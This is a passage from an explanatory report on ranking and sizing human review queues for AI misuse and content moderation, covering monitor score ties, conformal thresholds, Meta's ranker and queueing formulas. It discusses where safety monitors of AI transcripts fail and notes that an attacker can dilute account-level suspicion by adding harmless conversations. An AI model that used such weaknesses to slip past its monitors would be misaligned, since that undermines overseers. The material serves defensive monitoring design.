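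The floor matters more as the budget shrinks. Pramod and colleagues chose a 10% limit because most monitors could meet it. They also tried a 2% limit on three main monitors, each tested on both threats, and in five of the six cases no threshold was strict enough to meet it. Even a 2% limit is about 20 times what the invented service's reviewers can handle.

The simplest remedy is to ask the monitor for several scores and average them. The average of five whole-number scores from 1 to 10 has 46 possible values instead of 10. In the benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, gave only one whole-number score per message. A threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless transcripts, which was over the limit, and a threshold of 10 flagged no harmless transcripts but caught only 55% of the attacks. A single score doesn't always lead to this many missed attacks, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna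 also gave only one per message and caught about 96%.

Averaging can't separate cases that get a 10 every time. The monitor with the 63% floor was already averaging five scores. A finer scale can't separate them either if the monitor keeps choosing the top value, as several did when Pramod and colleagues asked for a probability between 0 and 1. The safety models avoided most ties on decomposition attacks. They answer "safe" or "unsafe", and the score is the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" before it picks a word. This takes one short call and gives an almost continuous score.

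A second scorer can also break the ties. In the invented service, it would read only the 5,000 conversations with the top mark, or 0.5% of traffic, so the company could afford a much more expensive model. The second scorer should probably be a different kind of monitor, because Pramod and colleagues cite a study in which three different monitors improved results 2.4 times as much as three copies of one. Asking the same monitor to reason longer is less reliable. With Qwen3.6, this used 38 to 113 times as many tokens and slightly lowered the AUC, while with Gemma 4 it brought a small improvement.

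A sudden increase in ties can also indicate a technical fault. When Pramod and colleagues ran Qwen3.6 with its default settings, the model used up its permitted output on reasoning before it reached a score, and their software recorded the lowest score instead. One monitor's AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.500, and the number of distinct scores fell from 303 to 10. Counting distinct scores is easy and doesn't require knowing which cases are harmful, so a service can do it every day.

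### A classifier for images of child abuse

In November 2026 OpenAI released a free classifier that detects previously unknown child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including AI-generated images. Applicants must be able to review flagged content and report it to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, an organisation that makes free moderation software.

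Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that investigators and platforms use such classifiers to prioritise cases as well as to filter uploads. Some tools produce the ranking directly. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* lists one from Google that assigns each image or video a review priority.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports a comparison on images that users had uploaded. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Finding the same number in 52% as many images would raise precision by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9, which matches OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse. Reviewers would have about half as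 many images to look at, and fewer ordinary users would have their pictures examined by a stranger.

This comparison is more useful than a precision figure from a laboratory test, because both tools processed real uploads with the same base rate. It doesn't give the precision itself, which could have risen from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 80%. Early users reported results that are hard to compare. At fal, which hosts image-generating models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At the video service invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. Each figure depends on how much abuse the company's users upload and where the company sets the threshold, and a ban may require more evidence than a confirmed flag.

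The detection rate also varies widely between racial groups, which the average doesn't show. Citing OpenAI's model card, a document that describes how a model was built and how well it performs, Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. They point out that other developers of such classifiers don't publish model cards, so nobody can tell whether competing tools do better.

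Ranking could make this gap worse. Suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread. A recall of 61.3% then means that images tagged as Black score, on average, 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations below the other groups' averages. If a small audit budget raised the cut-off by one standard deviation, recall would fall to about 24% for these images and to between 51% and 62% for the others. Recall for children tagged as Black would drop from about 70% of the other groups' recall to less than half. Designers should therefore measure each group's recall at the cut-off that reviewers will reach, whether or not they have a legal duty to treat people equally.

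### Thresholds with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

A service that also blocks some cases automatically needs a threshold, and it can choose one with a statistical guarantee. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to a monitor that scores a model's output step by step and stops the output as soon as one score crosses the threshold.

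Suppose the designer has n harmless conversations and notes the highest suspicion score in each. If a new harmless conversation comes from the same kind of traffic, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined order. A threshold that k of the n conversations exceed will therefore flag the new one with a probability of at most (k + 1)/(n + 1). To keep false alarms within a limit ε, the designer picks the lowest threshold for which

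(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

For a limit of 0.1%, or about 1,000 false alarms a day in the invented service, this takes at least 999 harmless conversations. With 999, the threshold must be high enough that none of them scores above it. With 9,999, up to nine may score above it.

The guarantee holds on average over all the samples the designer might have drawn, so the true false-alarm rate may exceed the target for any one sample. With 999 conversations, there is a 37% chance that the true rate is above 0.1% (0.999 to the power of 999). Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that limits this chance to a level the designer chooses. To limit it to 5%, the sample must contain at least about 3,000 harmless conversations, since 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is just under 0.05. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* acknowledges that statisticians worked out such minimum sample sizes before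 anyone used them for language models.

*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* compares the method with a more complicated one, e-valuator, at a false-alarm limit of 20%. E-valuator analyses the whole history of scores instead of only the latest. The last two columns show how much of the output the model had produced, on average, when the alarm came.

| What the monitor had to detect | Caught by the simple threshold | Caught by e-valuator | Alarm point, simple threshold | Alarm point, e-valuator |
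|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong maths solutions by Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Wrong maths solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful outputs in the FineHarm dataset | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Harmful conversations in Anthropic's red-teaming data | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The simple threshold stayed within its false-alarm limit in all four tests, but its recall ranged from 32% to 99.5%. Schirmer and colleagues attribute the difference between the two harmfulness tests to the models that produced the scores. They used a model trained on FineHarm for the FineHarm test, and a general-purpose version of Llama Guard for the red-teaming data. A monitor can therefore have a guaranteed false-alarm rate and still miss most of the harm. The 20% limit in these tests was also far too high for a large service. At that rate, the invented service would interrupt about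 200,000 harmless conversations a day.

All of this assumes that the designer's sample is "exchangeable" with future traffic, which *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) explains. This means, roughly, that new conversations must look like further draws from the same source. A new product or a new group of customers can suddenly break that assumption. Changes in attackers' methods affect a guarantee on missed harm, which Schirmer and colleagues also offer, because it requires a sample of attacks that resemble future ones. A guarantee on false alarms is unaffected by such changes because it concerns only harmless conversations.

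The guarantee also covers harmless users only as a whole. The overall rate can be 0.1% even if the monitor flags 5% of conversations from a group, such as security researchers, that accounts for 1% of traffic.

Thresholds set this way seem to work fairly well when the traffic stays the same. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) tested them on software that sorts security alerts. The thresholds kept errors below a 5% target in 16 of 18 settings, compared with 12 of 18 when the software simply accepted the language model's first choice.

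## Choosing which cases come first

The best order for a review queue depends on what would happen to each case without a review. Sorting by suspicion score is right only if every harm is equally bad and nothing happens to a case until a person reads it. Few services meet either condition, because harms vary widely in severity and software often blocks some cases by itself.

### What a review is worth

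As before, p is the probability of harm, L the loss from a missed harm and C the loss from a wrong block. Assume for now that reviewers always judge correctly and reach a case in time to prevent the harm.

If only reviewers can block, a case that nobody reads goes through, with an expected loss of pL, where p is the probability of harm and L is the loss if it happens. A review avoids that expected loss, so it is worth pL. Reviewing a conversation with a 2% chance of a loss of 1,000 is worth 20, so it should come before reviewing one with a 90% chance of a loss of 10, which is worth 9.

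If software acts by itself, it blocks a case when p is above C / (L + C) and lets it through otherwise. Either way it accepts the smaller of two expected losses, and that loss is all a reviewer can still save:

value of a review = min(pL, (1 − p)C)

The expected benefit of human review is zero when the software is certain and highest when blocking and not blocking are equally bad, so borderline cases should come first. The border is at p = C / (L + C), where p is the probability that a case is harmful, L is the loss from allowing a harmful case, and C is the loss from blocking a harmless one. With L = 10 and C = 1, the border is at about 9.1%.

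| Probability of harm | What the software does alone | Value of a review if only reviewers can block | Value of a review if the software acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | lets it through | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | blocks it | 9 | 0.1 |

If only reviewers can block cases, reviewing one with a 90% chance of being harmful does ten times as much good as reviewing one with a 9% chance. If the software has already blocked both, reviewing the 90% case does only about a ninth as much good as reviewing the 9% case, because the review helps only if the case is harmless and should be released.

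A service that uses the wrong order can waste much of its audit budget. Suppose the invented service could read only 100 conversations a day. The 100 most suspicious conversations include 40 harmful ones, while the 100 most borderline include about 11.

| Loss avoided per day | Most suspicious 100 | Most borderline 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Only reviewers can block | 400 | about 110 |
| Software blocks above 3.57 | 60 | about 90 |

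In the bottom row, the software has already blocked all 100 of the most suspicious cases, so reviewers can only unblock the 60 harmless users among them. With the full 1,000 reviews, the mistake matters much less because the two lists differ by only about ten conversations a day, which are so suspicious that the borderline order would skip them.

When software blocks at the right threshold, no review is worth more than C, however large L is. The order then depends mainly on how much damage a wrong block does, so a business that has lost its account should come before a user who has lost one reply. This changes if managers set the threshold too high. With a threshold of 4.8, an unblocked case just below it has an 80% chance of harm, and reviewing it is worth 8, compared with 0.2 for a blocked case just above it.

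British regulators recommend both orders, for different situations. Ofcom, the media regulator, published its draft *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* in June 2026, when it was not yet in force. The draft advises large or high-risk platforms to rank suspected illegal content by how many people might see it, how severe the harm is and how likely the content is to be illegal. But where software removes images that match known child abuse material, it advises having people review the most likely false positives first. The UK government's *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice for user-to-user services* adds a measure for intimate images shared without consent. The amount of human review for these images should reflect both the harm to the people shown (L) and the effect of a wrong decision (C).

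### When the borderline isn't the best place to look

Some borderline cases aren't worth a reviewer's time. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, show that having people review only the posts between two thresholds of predicted harm works if actual harm varies equally around the prediction for all posts, but not if some types of post are less predictable than others.

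For example, suppose that posts of one type each do either 0.1 units of harm or 0.1 units of good, with equal probability. These posts are exactly borderline, but a wrong decision matters little, so reviewing one saves only 0.05 units on average. Posts of a second type each do either 4 units of harm or 2 units of good, also with equal probability. They are clearly harmful on average, so the software removes them all, which loses an average of 1 unit of good per post. Reviewing a post of the second type is therefore worth 20 times as much, even though the software's decision looks less doubtful.

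A ranking can also account for the reviewer's own mistakes. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) rank cases by the difference between the software's expected error and the human's. They tested this on photographs of the retina, which doctors examine for damage caused by diabetes. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the images and an algorithm on 4%. When the algorithm handled some of the images and doctors gave the rest more attention, errors fell to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, so the doctors could spend their time on those it handled badly.

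As with holds, a fallible reviewer can do more harm than good. Suppose reviewers miss one harmful conversation in five, with L = 10 and C = 1 again. At p = 0.09, a review still reduces the expected loss by about 0.7. At p = 0.9, where the software has blocked the conversation, the reviewer would wrongly release it 18% of the time, which adds an expected loss of 1.8 to avoid one of 0.1. Reviewers who miss more than about 1% of harmful cases shouldn't overturn such blocks without new information, such as an appeal that explains what the user was doing.

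### How Meta ranked posts

The best-documented ranker for harmful content is one that Meta used on its social media platforms, which Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, describe. At the end of 2021, Meta's reviewers judged over 2 million posts and other items a day. Software had already removed the clear violations, so the ranker ordered the rest by a version of pL, which Meta called integrity value:

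integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

Only future views count because a reviewer can't undo past ones. A statistical model predicts future views from how similar posts spread, accounting for how each burst of attention attracts more. Severity is a number that Meta assigns to each type of violation, with zero for harmless posts.

The constant keeps severe posts from ranking low just because few people will see them. With a constant of 1,000, for example, a post with severity 100 and 50 expected views has an integrity value of 105,000, slightly more than a post with severity 1 and 100,000 expected views. Without the constant, the severe post's value would be only 5,000.

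Nobody knows a post's severity before a reviewer has read it, so the system has to predict it. Meta had many risk models, from machine-learning systems trained to find hate speech or nudity to simple rules that search for certain phrases. A score of 0.8 from one model might mean something quite different from 0.8 from another. Meta's system makes the scores comparable in four steps:

1. It divides each model's scores into ranges.
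2. For each range, it compares the scores with the severity that reviewers found, and calculates a factor that converts one into the other. If scores of about 0.8 go with an average severity of 2, the factor is 2.5.
3. It adds a margin for uncertainty to each factor.
4. It multiplies each model's score by the resulting factor and takes the highest result as the post's predicted severity.

Since harmless posts have a severity of zero, the prediction reflects both how bad a violation would be and how likely it is.

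The margin in the third step is an upper confidence bound, a standard technique in "bandit" methods, which balance using what is known against trying what is uncertain. The margin is large for a model whose flags reviewers have rarely judged, and it halves when they have reviewed four times as many similar posts. Posts flagged by a new model therefore rank higher in the queue until reviewers learn whether the model is any good.

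Avadhanula and colleagues give the example of racist comments about Black football players after a European Championship final. The comments used emojis that are harmless elsewhere. Retraining the existing models would have taken too long, so Meta wrote a rule that looked for these emojis in discussions of football. The system updated its factors every five minutes and gave less weight to older reviews, so it could quickly start relying on such a rule and later stop.

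One weakness of taking the highest prediction is that it ignores agreement between models. A post that five models rate as slightly suspicious ranks no higher than it would if only one did.

### What the test showed

Meta tested the system from 9 to 20 August 2021 against its predecessor, a single model for all types of violation. Reviewers judged 1,184,526 cases in the old order and 963,908 in the new one. With the same reviewing capacity, the new order increased total integrity value by 13%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9% to 25.2%. The system was probably an improvement, but the gain could have been close to zero or about twice the estimate.

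Integrity value was also what the new system was built to maximise, so the test can't show whether Meta's severity numbers were sensible or whether users had a better experience.

Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the old system would have needed about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year to match the new one. That is about an hour a week for each of Meta's roughly 15,000 reviewers, or perhaps 3% of their working time. This seems too little to produce a 13% gain, since reviews further down a list are usually worth less than those at the top. The estimate may cover only part of Meta's review work.

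### Posts whose harm is still unknown

Meta's system ranked posts by how fast their integrity value was changing, rather than by the value itself, because a post that will gain 50,000 views this evening is more urgent than one that will gain 100,000 over a month. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) shows that ranking by current views and ranking by expected future views can both be wrong when nobody yet knows which posts will spread.

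In their example, a text post and a video arrive in every period, and reviewers can read only one item per period. An unreviewed text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods. An unreviewed video does 3 units in the first period, and then either stops spreading or does 6 units in each of the next four, with equal probability. Ranking by current harm (3 against 2) and ranking by expected total harm (15 against 10) both put the video first, so under either rule reviewers always choose the video and every text post does its full 10 units of harm.

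It is better to leave each new video for one period and review it only if it spreads. Every video then does 3 units of harm, but half the text posts get a review, so the average loss per period falls from 10 to 8.

For practical use, Gocmen and colleagues propose adding a post's views in the latest period to a prediction of its future views, then multiplying the sum by the probability of a violation. The prediction counts future views only up to a cap, which prevents a small chance of millions of views from dominating the order. Reviewers can still act if the post begins to spread. In simulations with the real view histories of YouTube videos and made-up violation probabilities, this method reduced the views of violating posts by at least 3.6% compared with existing rules. It matched the existing rules' results with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. No platform has reported a live test.

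An AI company could apply the same idea to an account that has made one ambiguous request. The reviewer should wait if the next few requests will show what the user wants and little harm can happen in the meantime.

### What Meta changed in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Meta focused its search for violations on illegal and high-severity content and relied more on users to report the rest. In effect, this set the severity of milder violations close to zero until someone reported them. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half, while violating content remained about as rare as before in most categories.

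Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* points out that Meta didn't explain how it calculated the fall in mistakes. Meta removed fewer posts (spam removals, for example, fell from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter), which would reduce the number of wrong removals even if the software were no more accurate. Judging the change also requires knowing what share of removals were wrong.

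A larger change followed in March 2026, when *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of the reviewing, including repetitive work and areas such as scams, where offenders keep changing their methods. People would still make the highest-stakes decisions, such as those on appeals against closed accounts and reports to the police. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) reports a plan to raise that share to over 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

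As software makes more of the decisions, the second formula for the value of a review becomes the relevant one. Appeals fit it well because users who appeal often have information about their own posts that the software lacks. But hardly anyone appeals when the software leaves a harmful post up, so Meta also needs people to look for such posts.

According to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), Meta employees say that the new systems misunderstand nuance, especially in languages other than English, and remove posts they should keep. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both could be true, because the systems could do better on average but worse in some languages. The retina study suggests that Meta should assign its remaining reviewers to those languages, which would be difficult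 if the teams that cover them have shrunk. An employee quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their staff.

### A formula for AI misuse

A private conversation with an AI system has no audience, so views can't measure its harm. The closest equivalent is what the user will do next if nobody intervenes. Suppose a reviewer can still prevent a share r of the harm from the conversation under review, and that a ban would also prevent n further harmful conversations on average. The value of a review is then

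p × severity × (n + r)

This formula has the same form as Meta's integrity value, with n replacing future views and r replacing the constant. With r = 0.3 and n = 1, it gives 1.3 conversations' worth of harm per find, as in the earlier example of repeat offenders.

Suppose one user is 60% likely to be writing phishing emails and would do so five more times. With a severity of 1, the review is worth 0.6 × 5.3, or about 3.2. Another user has a 2% chance of planning a chemical attack, with a severity of 1,000, and has already read the reply, so r is zero. If a ban would prevent an average of 0.1 further conversations like this, the review is worth 2, and if it would prevent 0.2, the review is worth 4. A small change in n, which is mostly guesswork, therefore reverses the order. A company could improve its guesses by counting what users did before it discovered their accounts, in cases where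 it discovered them late. It should also use a lower n where banned users can easily open new accounts.

Severity should depend on what the user gained as well as on the topic. A question about malware might lead to a textbook definition, a refusal or a working program. A monitor that reads only the request would give all three the same severity, so it should also read the reply and assess what it adds to information the user could easily find elsewhere.

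A few broad severity classes with weights such as 1, 10 and 100 are probably enough, and more precise numbers would be hard to defend. Annotators disagree even about broad classes. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025), a study in which people labeled videos for harm, notes that one annotator might rate mild hate speech as low severity and another as high. When the first two annotators disagreed, a third made a final review.

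When two annotators disagree over whether a case should have a weight of 1 or 100, their disagreement changes the case's value as much as the difference between a 1% and a 100% chance of harm. If both are equally likely to be right, compromising on "medium" would undervalue the case, because the expected weight is 50.5, about five times the medium weight.

### Messages, conversations or accounts

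A service also has to decide whether to rank messages, conversations or accounts. Single messages are quick to review, and ranking them works when a request is harmful by itself, such as a demand for a bomb recipe. Ranking conversations catches requests that are harmful only in combination. Ranking accounts also catches users who spread such requests over many conversations, but reviewers then need more time per case and read more of each user's private text.

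Meta gives an example from account security. Someone logs in to an account from a new place, changes the password and edits the profile. Each step looks harmless when reviewed on its own, but together they suggest a thief has taken over the account.

Weak signals from the same account can add up to strong evidence, and we can calculate how strong with the same arithmetic that turns a score into a probability. In the invented service, a conversation with a score of 2 has about a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful. Reviewers will never see it, because around 23,000 conversations a day score higher. Suppose an account has six conversations that each score 2. A score s multiplies the odds of harm by e^(3s − 4.5), which is e^1.5 for each conversation and e^9, or about 8,100, for all six. If one account in 5,000 is harmful, the odds that this one is harmful are about 8,100 to 4,999, a probability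 of 62%. That makes the account as suspicious as a single conversation that scores 4.5, and only about 17 conversations a day score higher than that.

This calculation assumes that an account's conversations are either all harmful or all harmless, and that the monitor's errors are independent. Neither assumption is reliable. A crime novelist may trigger the same false alarm six times, and the calculation would count one mistake as six pieces of evidence. An attacker can also exploit the formula by adding harmless conversations. Two conversations with a score of 0 would multiply the odds by e^(−9) and return this account to a chance of one in 5,000.

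Ranking each account by its highest score avoids that trick but is unfair to heavy users. A harmless account with 1,000 conversations has a 60% chance that at least one of them scores above 3.12. Comparing an account with others of its size is better. About 2.3% of harmless conversations score above 2, so a harmless account with 20 conversations has only about a 1 in 250,000 chance of six or more such scores, if the errors are independent.

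Sometimes even an account is too small a unit to rank. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes rival AI laboratories that collected Claude's answers on a large scale to train their own models. One typical prompt asked the model to act as an expert data analyst and give insights based on real data, a request many ordinary customers might make. The requests became suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* adds that they all targeted the same narrow ability. A ranking of messages, conversations or individual accounts could miss this pattern, so a service also needs a way to group accounts that behave alike and rank each group as one case.

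Using two review lists seems best for most services. Reviewers could work through a list of accounts or groups, with the most suspicious messages in each marked, and a separate list of single conversations to catch harms that one reply can cause.

### Who sets the severity weights

A severity weight expresses how much of one harm is worth tolerating to prevent another. If malware has a weight of 10 and harassment a weight of 1, the service would rather find one malware author than nine harassers. Engineers can't derive these weights from data, just as a tax office can't determine from its records whether to look for the largest debts or the most frequent errors.

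The managers responsible for the service's policies should therefore set the weights, with advice from people who know the harms, and write down their reasons. Ofcom's draft code similarly asks platforms to prepare a prioritisation policy that considers, among other things, possible harm to children, but it doesn't prescribe any numbers. A useful check is to show managers pairs of real cases in the order the weights imply and ask whether they agree.

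The team that builds the ranker shouldn't be able to change the weights on its own, particularly if managers judge the team by total severity found. Doubling the weight of a common, easily detected harm would raise that total without preventing any more harm. When the weights do change, the service should recalculate earlier results with the new weights before comparing them with later ones.

### Reserved places for rare, grave harms

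Reviewers may never reach a rare harm, even one with a high severity weight, if common harms take up all their time. In the invented service, the last conversations that reviewers reach each have about a 2.5% chance of harm. With a severity of 1, each of these reviews is worth 0.025, ignoring how much of the harm a reviewer can still prevent. Suppose another 50 conversations a day each have a one in 10,000 chance of involving something 100 times as bad. Reviewing one of those is worth 0.01, so reviewers would never read any of them.

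If the probabilities and weights are right, this result is correct, and reserving places would make the queue worse. But the monitor has seen few examples of rare harms, so its estimates for them are often badly wrong, and they will stay wrong if nobody reviews the cases. If the true chance is ten times the estimate, reviewing one of these cases is worth 0.1, four times as much as the review it would replace.

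The last 50 places in the queue contain only about 1.3 of the 91 harmful conversations that reviewers find each day, so the service could reserve 5% of its audit budget for grave harms and miss only about 1.4% of the harmful conversations it now finds. Meta's upper confidence bounds serve a similar purpose more flexibly, but they help only if some risk model already covers the harm.

The share of review places reserved for specific harms should stay small. Meta once gave each type of violation a fixed amount of reviewing time, but abandoned this because the fixed amounts couldn't keep up with changes in what people posted. A service can avoid this problem by reserving places only for the few harms it considers catastrophic and returning unused places to the general queue each day.

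## Sizing and running the review queue

### How many reviewers to hire

A ranked list works with any number of reviewers, so managers have to decide how much of it is worth reading. In the invented service, reviewers find another 17 or 18 harmful conversations a day each time the audit budget doubles, but each extra find takes more reviews as the budget grows.

| Conversations reviewed per day | Harmful ones found | Reviews per extra find, compared with the row above |
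|---|---|---|
| 500 | 74 | – |
| 1,000 | 91 | about 30 |
| 2,000 | 108 | about 57 |
| 4,000 | 126 | about 110 |
| 8,000 | 144 | about 230 |

Managers can decide whether to hire more reviewers by looking at the last conversation that reviewers reach. With 1,000 reviews a day, that conversation has a 2.5% chance of being harmful. If reviewers can still prevent 30% of the harm, reading it prevents 0.75% of the loss L on average. If a review takes five minutes and a reviewer costs $30 an hour, each review costs $2.50, so extra reviewers pay for themselves if L is more than about $330. A conversation that helps someone defraud even one person could easily cost more than that.

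Reviewing 1,000 cases a day at five minutes each takes 83 hours, which requires 14 people who each review for six hours. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a paper on how Facebook plans its review work, reports that productive hours often fall short of hours worked, so managers should measure productive hours before they hire.

### What a surge does

Suppose the service's harmless traffic doubles, perhaps because of a new product or because someone is deliberately flooding the queue, while harmful conversations stay at 200 a day. A fixed threshold of 3.12 now sends about 1,909 cases a day to reviewers who can read 1,000, so the backlog grows by 909 a day. After ten days, a new case waits behind about 9,000 others. If reviewers take the oldest cases first, they find only about 47 harmful conversations a day instead of 91, and up to nine days late.

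The backlog also outlasts the surge. When traffic returns to normal, 1,000 cases arrive each day and 1,000 leave, so every case still waits nine days. If the service hired enough people to review another 100 cases a day, it would take three months to clear the backlog.

In a ranking design, the cut-off rises from 3.12 to 3.31 and reviewers still read 1,000 conversations a day. They find about 76 harmful ones, far more than with the overloaded threshold but 15 fewer than before. Nothing looks wrong, because the queue is its usual length and reviewers finish on time.

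The two failures therefore need different warning signs. With a fixed threshold, the length of the queue and the age of its oldest case show the problem within a day or two. With a ranking, the cut-off is the best sign. The number of finds varies by nine or ten a day by chance, so a day with 76 isn't unusual. The cut-off normally varies by only about 0.01, so a rise of 0.19 clearly signals a problem unless someone has just changed the monitor.

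The cut-off also helps to explain a fall in finds. Reviewers would find about 76 harmful conversations a day either during the surge or if traffic stayed the same and the number of harmful conversations fell to 166. The cut-off rises during the surge but would stay at about 3.11 in the second case. Managers may prefer to see the number of unread cases that score above the usual cut-off, which is about 909 a day during the surge.

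### Reserve capacity

Review delays rise sharply as reviewers' workload approaches the hours they have available. Makhijani and colleagues show this with Facebook's simulator, which replays past cases, reviewers' schedules and skills, and the growth in each post's views. In one test, planners considered moving a queue to a review centre in Texas, where reviewers had 1,660 hours available and 1,601 hours of work. The move would have added 52 hours of work, raising the share of their time in use from 96.4% to 99.6% and the average time from a case's arrival to its decision from 189 seconds to 1,343 seconds.

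The simplest queueing model explains most of this increase. With one reviewer and cases that arrive at random, the average wait is

review time × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the reviewer's time in use. Going from 96.4% to 99.6% makes the wait about nine times as long, because the spare time shrinks from 3.6% to 0.4%. In the simulation, the total time became about seven times as long.

Facebook simulates such changes because they are hard to reverse and hard to test on part of the system. Many reviewers work on several queues, so a change to one queue affects the others. The simulator can also add cases to imitate a surge, such as one an election might cause. It can remove reviewers with a certain skill too, because a service can have enough reviewers in total but too few who read Thai, for example.

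Reviewers of a ranked list never have spare time, since there is always another conversation to read. But if they interrupt routine work for urgent cases, an urgent case waits only behind other urgent ones. In the one-reviewer model, a new urgent case waits on average about a ninth of the length of a review if urgent cases take up 10% of the reviewer's time, and nine times the length of a review if they take up 90%. The time spent on routine cases can therefore serve as spare capacity for urgent ones, provided that the service keeps the urgent class small and has someone on duty at night.

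### Deciding which cases may join the queue

Lykouris and Weng separate three decisions that services often base on a single score. Classification is choosing what happens to a case immediately, such as whether a post stays visible. Admission is choosing whether the case joins the review queue, and scheduling is choosing which waiting case the next free reviewer gets. A service can combine these freely, for example by removing a post and admitting it to the queue in case the removal was wrong.

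Deciding which conversations to admit to the review queue is hard even for a service that ranks everything, because nobody knows the day's top 1,000 until the day is over. A conversation that scores 3.2 at nine in the morning belongs in the queue on a normal day but not during the surge.

Lykouris and Weng propose admitting a case if the loss that a review would avoid is greater than the delay it would cause to other cases. They estimate this delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. The rule is to admit a post if

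β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

Here r is the average loss per period from the software's mistakes on that type of post, ℓ is the post's lifetime (the number of periods for which people see it), and Q is the number of posts of that type in the queue. The weight β is 1/√(Kℓ_max), where K is the number of types and ℓ_max is the longest lifetime of any type.

Suppose there are two types of post, and people see posts of both types for 800 periods. Then β is 1/√1,600, or 1/40. If the software's mistakes on one type cause a loss of 0.5 per period, a new post of that type joins the queue as long as no more than 10 are waiting. If mistakes on the other type cause a loss of 0.1, a post joins only if no more than two are waiting. Less important cases therefore reach reviewers only when the queue is short.

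A fixed threshold can't adjust like this. In Lykouris and Weng's worst case, one post arrives in every period, and a reviewer finishes one every two periods on average. All posts look alike to the software, so the threshold must admit either every post or none. If it admits none, the reviewer sits idle. If it admits all of them, the queue grows until the reviewer reaches each post only after its lifetime has ended, when nobody else sees it any more.

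Lykouris and Weng measure each rule by its extra loss compared with an idealised plan made with advance knowledge of the arrival rates and staffing. In the worst case, a fixed threshold's extra loss grows in proportion to the posts' lifetime, while their rule's grows with the square root of that lifetime. If posts stayed visible for 100 times as long, the fixed threshold's extra loss could be 100 times as large, and their rule's about 10 times. They also prove that no deterministic rule based on the length of the queue can avoid this square-root growth.

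The simulation covered 500,000 periods in which the number of reviewers switched between nine and two. The new rule's extra loss stayed close to zero for lifetimes from 50 to 500 periods, while the loss for the five alternatives generally grew in proportion to the lifetime. One of these alternatives adjusted to arrival rates and staffing but ignored the queue itself, so accounting for the staffing schedule isn't enough. The size of the benefit on a real platform is uncertain, because the simulated reviewers never made mistakes and the software had the correct average harm for each type of post.

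### Harm per minute of review

Review times also affect the best order. Suppose case A causes 100 harmful views an hour and takes 10 minutes to review, while case B causes 60 an hour and takes 2 minutes. If the reviewer starts with B, A waits 2 minutes and gains about 3 harmful views. If the reviewer starts with A, B waits 10 minutes and gains 10. (Each case also gains views during its own review, but that number is the same in either order.)

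In general, with harm rates h and review times t, starting with B costs h_A × t_B and starting with A costs h_B × t_A. B should therefore go first if

h_B / t_B > h_A / t_A

Here the ratios are 30 for B and 10 for A. The same comparison works for any two neighbouring cases in a queue, so the best order is from highest ratio to lowest. Queueing theorists call this the cμ rule, where c is the cost of delay and μ is the speed of service.

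A similar rule applies when reviewers don't have time to read everything. The service should rank conversations by the value of each review divided by the minutes it takes. A conversation that takes twice as long to read then needs about twice the chance of harm to get the same priority, which means a score about 0.23 higher in the invented service. The service should limit this adjustment, or users could avoid review by making their conversations very long.

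### When predictions are wrong or harm changes

The cμ rule requires each case's true harm rate, but a service has only predictions. As with severity, the service should multiply the harm rate by the probability of harm. If only 30% of the posts that a classifier labels "hate speech" are hate speech and the rest are harmless, each labeled post should count at 30% of the usual rate for hate speech.

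In *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024), Lee, Namkoong and Zeng extend this correction to queues where the harm from delay rises as a case gets older. Their rule uses the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often it mistakes each class for another. They prove the rule is close to optimal for a single reviewer with just enough time to keep up. In a simulated queue with ten classes, the rule also outperformed the best of 672 versions of a deep reinforcement learning system, which learned by trial and error.

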